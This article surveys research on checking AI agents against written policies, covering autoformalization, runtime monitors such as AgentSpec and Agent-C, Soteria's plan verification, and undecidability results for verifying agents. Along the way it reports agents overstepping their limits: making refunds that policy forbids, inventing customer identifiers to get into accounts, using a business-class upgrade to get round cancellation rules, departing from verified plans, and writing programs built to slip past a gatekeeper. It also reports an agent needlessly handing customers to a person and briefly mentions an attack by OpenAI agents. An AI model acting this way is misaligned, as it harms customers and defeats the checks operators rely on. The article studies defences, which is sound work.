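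*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) applies a related idea to translation. Language models sometimes leave out part of a sentence, so the method generates many candidate formulas and discards those that fail a check for covering the sentence's clauses. This should catch dropped conditions. If the request had stated both halves of the sorting rule, for example, the check should reject a formula that included only one. The method can't supply a condition that the English never mentions, such as whether the passenger flew in the refund rule.

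Generating and checking more candidates costs more computing, but the greater difficulty is that correct parts can add up to a wrong whole. Ryanair's policy begins by saying that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later passage makes an exception for those whom the airline refused to board. ARc translated the two passages as separate rules:

(operated ∧ ¬flew) ⇒ ¬eligible

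denied_boarding ⇒ eligible

Each rule is a reasonable translation of its own passage, but together they imply that no one is ever denied boarding on a flight that operated. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger denied boarding on such a flight could have a refund, ARc rejected the answer as impossible. To fix this, someone has to read both passages together and add the exception to the first rule.

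### Expert review, clause by clause

An and colleagues had people revise the Ryanair translation and compared the two versions on 62 test answers. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, and approvals of correct answers rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The revision took several person-hours, but it could serve every later question about the policy. *ATA* (2025) similarly has a model formalise each set of terms and conditions once, then lets experts correct the result before anyone relies on it.

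The evidence that review works is thin, however. The test contained only 18 wrong answers, and a checker that approves 15% of wrong answers would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of approving none of them. Reviewers had also used some of the test questions while revising, and only about a third were held back. Longer documents also take much more work to review. ARc turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. A reviewer who reads them one at a time could easily miss a conflict like the one over denied boarding, so automatic tests for contradictions are also needed.

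Back-translation can make the review easier. In claimcheck, one language model describes the formula in English without seeing the request, and a second compares the description with the request. The request is hidden from the first model because a model that has just seen "sort a list" tends to read sorting into the formula. When Amster and colleagues let the first model see the request, average accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points.

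On contracts for short textbook programs in the language Dafny, claimcheck flagged 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the faithful contracts. Dafny's own verifier had passed all the mismatched contracts. On competition mathematics problems written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, claimcheck flagged 88.4% of the mismatches, while a single model that saw both texts and the same list of harmless rewrites flagged 95.9%. Claimcheck's advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms. That saves reviewers time, but for an agent that can move money, a missed mismatch is usually the worse error.

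Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, also translate the English description back into logic. A solver then checks whether the first and second formulas are equivalent. This step can give a proof, but only about how the two formulas relate to each other. If a model turns the refund rule into reading B, describes reading B accurately and formalises that description, the formulas will match even if the airline meant reading A. Amrollahi and colleagues warn against using the output in safety-critical systems without independent review by a qualified expert, even when it passes the check.

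### Why no check can prove the match

A person's intention is not a formal object, so no proof can show that a specification is equivalent to it. Each of these methods instead compares the specification with a substitute for the intention, such as a user's answer, a list of clauses, an expert's judgement or a second translation, and the substitute may be wrong. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow for checking programs in this way, but cautions that the workflow is not end-to-end verification because no formal guarantee covers all of the translations.

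A formal specification may have no settled intention to match. Ryanair's policy also left unclear what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. The policy's writers may never have considered this case. If so, a reviewer who picks a formula for it is making a new rule for the airline and needs the authority to do so.

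## Blocking single actions and verifying whole plans in customer service

Once people agree on a formula, a runtime monitor can check each proposed action against it, or a plan verifier can check the whole plan before the agent starts. Customer service is convenient for comparing the two methods because τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, supply written policies, working databases and simulated customers.

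### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing monitor rules. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but there may one day be another Bob, such as a new colleague, so the user adds a rule:

`trigger Transfer` · `check !is_to_family_member` · `enforce user_inspection`

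The rule is triggered when the agent tries to make a transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition holds if the recipient isn't family. The agent then pauses until the user approves or stops the transfer, which makes this rule a checkpoint. A payment to the son goes through without a pause. AgentSpec rules can also stop the agent, run a fixed substitute action, or report the broken rule to the model, which then produces a correction.

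Wang and colleagues tested such rules, which take milliseconds to check, on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car. In the code tests, the rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers, acting as the user, judged 58 of these harmless, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary, even though they had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. For the robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in all ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

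The harder part is programming the conditions. The rule against pouring water onto a laptop relies on a list of things that may get wet, so the robot can't water a plant that isn't on the list. When OpenAI's o1 model, rather than the researchers, wrote the household rules, the rules missed 29% of the hazards.

### What the next action does not show

An agent can drift from its task through a series of calls that each look ordinary. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses AgentSpec as a baseline, with three rules against destructive deletion, data uploads and access to system files. The tested failures included agents rewriting their own goals, which rules about file operations can't describe.

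A check can also be very accurate about whether an action will work without showing whether it is the right one. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) states this limit for a verifier of shell commands and code edits. The verifier uses the text of the action and the local environment, such as the installed programs and the current file, to check whether the agent can carry out the action validly and unambiguously. It does not check whether the change is correct.

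For shell commands, Althoubi's verifier checks whether the syntax is valid, the program exists, and the program's help text lists the options. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks caught half the errors and never rejected a valid command. Every false alarm came from the third check, because the software had failed to extract a real option from the help text. Skipping the most ambiguous kind of option reduced false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors, but only because the test contained no invalid options of that kind.

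The code edits show how the form of an action can make mistakes easier to catch. An agent can locate an edit by line number or by quoting the code it wants to replace. When Althoubi shifted the files by a line, edits with line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the code exactly either worked or failed with an error, which the agent could then correct. Similarly, in a booking system, "cancel the second reservation on the list" can cancel the wrong booking if the list changes, and using the reservation's ID, as in "cancel RES123", prevents that mistake. But if the passenger meant a different trip, cancelling RES123 would still be a valid action, so this kind of check wouldn't catch the error.

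Many customer-service rules depend on earlier steps or on stored data. Kamath and colleagues' monitor, Agent-C, checks the whole trace and can query the tools' records. In one of their hostile tests, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions included the policy against it. When Agent-C enforced a rule comparing the requested payment method with the one on record, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

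Agent-C also helps the model find an alternative. If the model's token probabilities are available, Agent-C discards the faulty call and has the model continue from just before it. With most commercial models, it has to request the whole response again. When the retries run out, it adds an error message with possible reasons to the model's context. But Agent-C has no plan, so the model still has to work out how to finish the task.

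### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how often agents finished their tasks when a verifier could block their tool calls. They tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. Each model worked under three designs, the simplest of which had it call the tools directly. In the other two, the same model also wrote a plan and judged each proposed action, and one of these added explicit safety rules from the policy to the judging instructions. Because the verifier was a language model, its verdicts were not formal proofs. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system let the last one through, although this happened in only 28 conversations.

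The table compares the simplest design with the one whose verifier had the safety rules. The "safely" columns give the safe success rate.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
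| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. In their review, Dantas and colleagues attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes, and they call the effect the verifier tax. Sah and colleagues use that term for the extra computing, with 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

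The explanation is also doubtful because the safe success rate was already close to zero without a verifier. The main cause in retail was that agents invented identifiers, which GPT-OSS-20B did in 93.7% of its retail conversations. In the study's example, the agent had no verifier, so it wasn't reacting to a block. A customer wants to change a delivery address but is reluctant to share personal details. The agent looks up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the test system accepts this, and the agent gains access to an account. τ-bench scored the task as a success.

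A verifier might not have stopped it either. Because agents find customers' accounts by searching, the verifier's instructions required it to approve every identity search, which would include a search for an invented person.

The 94% interception rate for GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations probably leaves out most of the invented identifiers. At that rate, the verifier would have stopped about 16 non-compliant calls for each one that got through. Invented identifiers got through in nearly every conversation, which would imply more than 4,000 rejections. Sah and colleagues count only 2,414 runs of rejections across both models and both domains, and over 95% of those runs were a single rejection.

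Blocking alone seems to have reduced task completion only slightly. Agents completed 18.7% of the tasks in which the verifier rejected something and no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% when neither happened. When both happened, they completed 7.7%. These rates include unsafe completions, and harder tasks may attract more rejections, so the differences can't be attributed to blocking alone. In one airline conversation, a passenger claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. According to the record, the ticket was uninsured basic economy and more than 24 hours old, but the agent still planned to refund it. After the verifier rejected the refund, the agent explained the policy, held to it when the passenger objected, and offered a transfer to a person.

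To block the invented identifiers, Sah and colleagues propose a "strict grounding gate", which would reject any identifier that didn't come from an earlier step in the session. This suits a runtime monitor because ordinary code can check it. The gate would also need to accept details from the customer's messages, since the first search always depends on them.

Nobody has replicated the study's figures, and Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade for certainty. Results from other monitors suggest that blocking doesn't have to lead to low safe success. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, Agent-C raised the safe success rate from 25.5% to 53.3%, while AgentSpec reached 37.4%. Stronger models gained less overall, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rising from 71.8% to 75.2% and GPT-5 from 66.1% to 70.6%. *interwhen* (2026), which tests policy checks that send feedback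 to the model, reports a gain of 30.7 percentage points in task reward on τ²-bench with a simulated customer, using about 5% more tokens. That reward measures task completion, not safe success, but the gain shows that a check with useful feedback can help an agent finish its task.

### Verifying the plan before the first call

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is in effect a reply to the verifier tax. The researchers, from Princeton and the software company Snowflake, argue that an agent needs a correct way to complete its task as well as a monitor that blocks wrong actions. Their system, Soteria, has the language model write a plan, proves that the plan obeys the policy, and only then lets the agent call any tools.

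The proof relies on two kinds of specification. A tool contract describes a single call. Its precondition states what must be true of the inputs, and its postcondition states what will be true of the result. A payment tool, for instance, might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number in return. A policy formula describes how calls relate to one another. Here is the rule that the agent must check for flown flights before it cancels a reservation:

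φ₁: ∀c: cancel. ∃c′: no_flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

The sign ≺ means "comes before", and rid is the reservation number. For every cancellation c, there must be an earlier call c′ to the tool no_flown for the same reservation, which confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. Soteria's language can also require one value to come from another. For example, requiring a refund amount to come from the reservation record prevents the model from making it up.

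A plan in Soteria is a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose arrows are steps, usually tool calls. A guard on an arrow is a condition that must hold before the agent can take that step. He and colleagues work through a plan for the request "Cancel reservation RES123", with the policy reduced to φ₁ and a rule that passengers can cancel only within 24 hours of booking:

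1. At LOOKUP, fetch the reservation.
2. At CHECK_AGE, calculate the hours since booking, hrs.
3. At CHECK_RULES, go to DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, and otherwise end at NOT_PERMITTED.
4. At DO_CANCEL, cancel the reservation and end at DONE.

The plan respects the 24-hour rule but never checks whether the passenger has flown. Soteria finds the omission by translating the plan into Dafny, the verification language also used in the tests of claimcheck. For each stage s, it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known when the plan reaches that stage. Each guard adds its condition, and each tool call adds its postcondition. Dafny then checks three things.

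The first is that every call meets its contract. If the plan calls tool a with inputs v under guard g, then what is known must imply the tool's precondition P:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v)

Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck. Every stage must be reachable, and where the plan branches, at least one guard must hold:

Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ)

The cancellation plan passes this check because hrs is always either at most 24 or more than 24.

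Last, Dafny checks that the plan complies with the policy. As it follows the plan, it keeps logs of the relevant calls, with their order, inputs and results. At each end point, it tests every policy formula against the logs. On the path to DONE, the log of cancellations has one entry and the log of no_flown calls is empty. Since φ₁ requires an earlier no_flown call for each cancellation, the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent has touched the booking, and returns the broken rule to the model so that it can add the missing check.

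A runtime monitor could also handle this case, by blocking the cancellation until the agent has checked for flown flights. Plan verification has a clearer advantage with rules about what must happen later. Suppose an agent must read back every file it writes. A monitor has to allow the write, as Agent-C does with an opened file, and if the agent never reads the file back, the monitor can only report this at the end of the task. A plan verifier can reject any plan that would let the agent finish without reading the file back after writing it.

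Writing a correct plan for a complicated request is difficult, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. A larger plan can use a sub-plan like a tool, relying on its contract without proving its steps again. Plans can't contain loops. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, Soteria verified 65 of 68 plans with the library and 38 of 60 without it. If the model hasn't produced a fully verified plan after eight retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the rules that remain unproven.

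### Why the monitor stays on

The model that carries out a Soteria plan can depart from it, in which case even full verification of the plan guarantees nothing about the agent's actions. Soteria therefore also runs a monitor that checks every proposed call against the contracts and formulas, using the actual trace. The monitor needs no solver because the calls now have real values that ordinary code can compare.

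When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way forward. Soteria shows it the plan as a flowchart and removes branches as results rule them out. For example, if the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears. Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the agent can take only the steps in the plan. This suits high-stakes work but can be needlessly rigid. If the passenger also asks about another reservation, RES456, strict mode blocks the lookup even though looking it up breaks no rule.

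He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks such as editing files and documents. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three guardrail systems, including AgentSpec. Soteria reached 100% conformance with all four language models on all three benchmarks, while none of the alternatives exceeded 93%.

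Each cell in the table gives two safe success rates, the first for the best of the four alternatives and the second for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

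The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The largest, for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, seems to have come mostly from getting the agent to act. Without guardrails, Opus made the expected change to the database in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a person. In one of these, it made 11 calls to gather everything it needed for an exchange, then transferred the case. With a Soteria plan that specified what to change and when, Opus completed the exchange in the same number of calls. A good plan can reduce unnecessary transfers as well as violations.

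### Which part does the work

To separate the effects of Soteria's parts, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the 50 airline tasks.

| Version of Soteria | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, not verified | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plan, verified | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
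| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone removed only three violations for each model, which could be chance in a test of this size. The monitor removed the rest. Most of those probably came from agents that departed from their plans, since nearly all the plans passed verification once the model had sub-plans.

He and colleagues didn't test Soteria's monitor without a plan, so their experiment can't separate the plan's contribution from the monitor's. The nearest comparison is AgentSpec, because they translated their formulas into its rules. In the main test with GPT-5.4-mini, the safe success rate on airline tasks was 50% for AgentSpec and 60% for Soteria. When they ran both systems five times, with Soteria limited to three planning retries to save money, AgentSpec averaged 48.0% and Soteria 50.8%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. AgentSpec averaged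 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria had none. For this model, the monitor's effect on violations is clear, but the plan's effect on success is uncertain. The gains for Claude Opus 4.6 are much larger than the variation between those repeated runs. He and colleagues did not test Agent-C, the other monitor with 100% conformance.

### Costs and the Toolathlon results

Soteria writes a new plan at every turn, so it costs more than the alternatives in customer service. With Claude Opus 4.6, the average airline task cost $0.80, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent, and the average retail task cost $0.64, compared with $0.37. Per safely completed task (average cost divided by the safe success rate), Soteria still cost more for airline tasks ($0.90 against $0.61) but slightly less for retail tasks ($0.71 against $0.80). With GPT-5.4-mini, the cost of an airline task rose from about 3 cents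 to 12.5 cents. Planning also makes the customer wait, typically between half a second and three seconds per turn, and occasionally up to eight.

On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria cut the cost with Opus from $0.97 to $0.43. But its safe success rates were low, between 9.3% and 18.6%. If violations are ignored, the unguarded Opus agent finished 13 of 43 tasks, while the one with Soteria finished 8. Only 5 of those 13 were free of violations, so Soteria had a higher safe success rate.

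Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the rules. Many of the Toolathlon formulas are general precautions, such as listing the directory before writing a file and reading it back afterwards. An agent that writes a correct file without these steps fails the safety test but may still have given the user what they wanted. The zero violations also came with much less activity. With Gemini 3 Flash, the unguarded agent wrote files 281 times and the agent with Soteria 62 times.

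### What "100%" covers

Soteria's 100% conformance score is measured against 98 formulas: 24 for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. A language model drafted them, and the researchers checked them against the policies and filled in gaps, which took a few hours per benchmark. They revised the list again while auditing the results, correcting formulas that misstated the policy and adding missing ones. The monitor enforces these same formulas, so a working monitor should score 100% on every rule that it can enforce by blocking a call. The safe success rate is a better measure of how useful the system is.

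The proofs also assume that the tool contracts are true. If no_flown reports that a passenger hasn't flown when they have, Soteria can prove a plan correct and then cancel a partly used ticket. After each tool acts, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition and stops the task if they conflict, but it can't detect a false answer that has the right form.

Some of the published formulas are looser than the policies they represent. One of Soteria's example plans follows the airline's insurance rule by checking that the reason for cancelling is health or weather, but the cancellation formula checks only whether the passenger has insurance. An agent could cancel an insured ticket because the passenger changed their mind, and the run would still count as conformant.

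Other gaps appear when an agent combines steps that the rules allow. In one test, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that the passenger could cancel it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of the 24 airline formulas forbids it. An agent could upgrade the booking, fetch it again, check for flown flights and then cancel it without violating any of them. The shop's authentication formulas require only a customer search before any change, so the search for John Doe would satisfy them.

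The airline formulas also omit the passenger's consent, because He and colleagues formalised only the rules that software can check from the record of tool calls, and passengers give consent in chat messages. An agent could therefore cancel an eligible booking that the passenger had only asked about, and Soteria would record no violation.

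## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Soteria's plans contain no loops, so a verifier has only finitely many paths to examine. But no verifier can accept every possible agent's code and always report correctly whether the agent could break a given rule. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Several recent papers apply the theorem to AI, and how much their results rule out in practice depends on the results' assumptions about the agent.

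### Rice's theorem and the reduction

Under Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a certain way. The only exceptions are behaviours that every program has or that none has. The theorem applies to what programs do, not how they are written. Software can easily check whether an agent's code contains the word "cancel", but no software can determine for every agent whether it will ever cancel anything.

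Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the exact version. Number all programs, and let φₓ be the function that program x computes. The function may be partial, meaning that the program runs forever on some inputs and returns nothing. Let P be a set of such functions that contains at least one of them but not all. Then the set

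{x : φₓ ∈ P}

is undecidable: no algorithm that always stops can tell, for every x, whether x belongs to it.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the prediction was "stops" and stopping if it was "loops forever".

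Now suppose that a perfect verifier V exists. It reads an agent's code, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the agent will ever cancel a booking without the passenger's confirmation. Take any program M and any input w. V could then solve the halting problem for them:

1. Write an agent A that begins by running M on w internally, without calling any tools.
2. Make A's next instruction cancel reservation RES123 without asking anyone. A reaches this instruction only if M stops.
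3. Give A's code to V, without running A.
4. If V reports a violation, M stops on w. If V reports none, M runs forever.

The construction works because of one equivalence:

A breaks the rule ⇔ M halts on w

Since M and w could be anything, V would decide the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so V can't exist. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses the same construction with a program that opens a safe, and credits the construction to Alfonseca and colleagues.

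The program inside the agent can be ordinary. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, it checks the even numbers from 4 upward for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody can currently certify the program.

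### Why the word "arbitrary" matters

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI models in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Scientific Reports). They assume that someone has already written a judge function, J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. They then prove that no program can decide, for an arbitrary model M, whether J(i, M(i)) is true for every input. They acknowledge that the proof restates established theorems, and they focus mainly on what remains possible.

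The theorem holds because V must handle arbitrary agents, including those built around the halting problem. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents. An agent with no access to a cancellation tool can't cancel a booking, and model checkers have proved properties of particular satellite agents. A developer can choose to build only agents that a verifier can handle. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

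Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems in a similar way, from components with proven properties and operations that preserve them. A standard neural network has a fixed number of layers, each with a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, the judge could in principle be used to check the network on all 2^L possible inputs. It takes less computation to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any rejected output with one that the judge is known to accept. The combined system always satisfies J, however badly the network behaves. But the replacement may be useless to the customer, and any flaw in J weakens the guarantee.

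An agent complicates this because it calls the model in a loop. Each response has a maximum length, but the loop might never end, and a judge that approves single responses doesn't automatically cover the whole run. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest making it costly to continue, with a utility function of the form

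U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R is the reward for reaching state s, and C is a penalty that grows with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The step limit is stronger because it can run in ordinary code outside the model, whereas the penalty works only if the agent maximises U, which we can't assume of a trained network. Halting doesn't guarantee safety, since an agent can cancel the wrong booking and then stop. Melo and colleagues note that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned.

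They describe their subject as "inner alignment", the question of whether a trained model is pursuing the intended objective. Their judge, however, receives only inputs and outputs, so even a perfect verifier for J couldn't distinguish two agents that pursue different goals through identical calls. In practice, investigators have much less to work from. When METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI agents in August 2026, it inferred the agents' motive afterwards from records and did not prove it.

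### What a finite certificate can show

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads each program before it runs. The gatekeeper has one set of rules for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and must support every verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that software can check in finite time. For each of three rules, the table shows whether such certificates can cover every program that breaks the rule, and whether they can cover every program that obeys it.

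| Rule | Certificates for every violation? | Certificates for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Its published output is the same whichever of two secrets it holds | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |

A violation of the first rule is easy to certify by stating the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden action. Anyone can check this by running the program for that long. Many safe programs, such as those that contain no forbidden instruction, also have certificates, but no set of certificates covers all safe programs. The secrecy rule is harder still because two outputs that match so far may differ later, and an output that seems to have ended early may only be slow.

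Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook misses, provided the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program. The program, q, searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If a certificate existed, q would find it and perform the forbidden action, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. Therefore no certificate exists, and q is safe because it searches forever without doing anything forbidden. Adding q to the rulebook as a special case doesn't help, because the same construction produces a safe program that the longer rulebook misses. Each such program is only a fixed amount longer than the software that checks the certificates.

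These hard cases seem to be rare among programs not designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and watching 32 steps missed 0.2%. Watching 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. These rates don't carry over to real agents, because random instructions don't resemble the code that a language model writes. An agent trying to get past a gatekeeper could also write a hard case on purpose.

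### Agents with limits

Pérez-Acle gives three conditions for applying the theorems to a real system. The agent must submit code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule must concern the code's visible behaviour. And every verdict must come with evidence that a machine can check.

An airline agent that carries out a Soteria plan doesn't meet the first condition. It has a fixed set of tools and a plan without loops, so the theorems don't prevent a verifier from checking every path. A coding agent that writes Python scripts and runs them without a time limit may meet all three conditions. If it does, no gatekeeper could correctly classify all its possible scripts in advance.

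A time limit makes the question decidable again. To find out whether a script does anything forbidden in its first T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. But no method that is always right can be much faster in every case. For any such checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a script that runs the checker on the script's own code, then does something forbidden if the result is "safe" and nothing forbidden if the result is "unsafe". If the checker finishes well before the limit, the script has enough steps left to make the result wrong. A quick check that only reads the code must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

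A runtime monitor such as Agent-C avoids the problem because it can block an unconfirmed cancellation when the model proposes one, without having to predict whether the model ever will. This works even if the agent can run arbitrary code, as long as that code can reach the booking system only through the monitor. Blocking actions can't ensure that the agent eventually answers a passenger, but the airline could replace that requirement with a deadline, such as transferring the conversation to a person after ten minutes.

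### Agents that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues that restrictions like these don't make it possible to verify artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper takes to be a system that can express any computation and modify itself without limit. In response to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that a system that rewrites itself might become any finite system. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 rules out an algorithm that decides which properties hold in all finite systems.

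This objection matters much less for an airline, which needs a guarantee only for the system it runs, not for every possible finite system. If the airline changes its tools or policy, it can verify the new version before using it.

In the second part of the paper, let Φ(x) be the program that x becomes after one round of self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for some kinds of modification Φ, no algorithm can decide for every x whether Φ(x) has the same safety status as x. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, to the property of keeping the same status.

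Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This is a stronger claim than the theorem, which rules out a single method that works for all self-modifying programs. Suppose an agent rewrites its customer-service advice every day but can cancel bookings only through a monitor that it can't modify. Its behaviour keeps changing, but one proof about the monitor covers the confirmation rule for every version. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that limiting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem but reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement, which seems a minor loss for an agent that handles refunds.

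The paper makes a similar argument about using one AGI to supervise another. A supervisor that could judge everything a general system might do would need to be just as general, and would then need a supervisor of its own. Again, this applies to supervising all of a system's behaviour, not to monitoring one rule about cancellations, which doesn't require understanding the agent.

### Decidable but expensive

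Even when an algorithm exists, it may take too long to be useful. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) classify this problem, intractability, as a shortage of time or memory. They put Rice's theorem in a separate category because it limits what can be deduced, however fast the computer.

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input in the worst case. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that neither kind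 has a polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved it.

Checking a model against a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), the kind used for the airline's confirmation rule, is either NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which temporal operators are allowed. *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) attributes this result to Sistla and Clarke and identifies restricted versions that are much easier. Checking formulas in CTL, a temporal logic that describes branching futures, is in P, according to *Model checking* (2019). Neither logic can fully replace the other, because each can express properties the other can't.

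Verification can be easier than these classifications make it sound. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) cites an algorithm for linear temporal logic whose running time grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the size of the model. Most rules for agents are short, so the difficulty usually comes from the size of the model, as in the satellite checks.

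Neural networks are hard to verify even when they are small. Reachability is the problem of deciding whether any input in an allowed range can produce an output in a forbidden range. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, for networks with a single layer and simple specifications. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the same for networks that use only ReLU units, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero.

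Language models are transformers, for which the known results are worse. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies simplified transformers whose attention units each pick out exactly one position in the text. Deciding whether two such transformers always behave identically is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with their size. The paper also cites a proof that verification is NEXP-hard for transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits, which rules out a polynomial-time method. If the number of digits is unbounded, verification is undecidable for some transformers, including the softmax type that most language models use.

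A deployed model has fixed precision and a maximum input length, so in principle its behaviour is decidable by trying every input. This is infeasible in practice, because even a 100-character message using only 26 letters and the space can take about 10¹⁴³ forms.

All these results describe the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses several of them to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but notes that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Soteria and Agent-C avoid most of the difficulty by checking only the plan or tool call the transformer produces, a much smaller object than the transformer itself.

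### A proof about a model of the world

A proof about an agent's effects holds only for the description of the world that it uses, as with the satellites. No theorem about computation covers this difficulty. Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation, for instance, is a specified event, not a model of harm. A booking system can record that an agent cancelled a reservation, but it doesn't contain the facts needed to tell whether the cancellation stranded someone on the way to a funeral.

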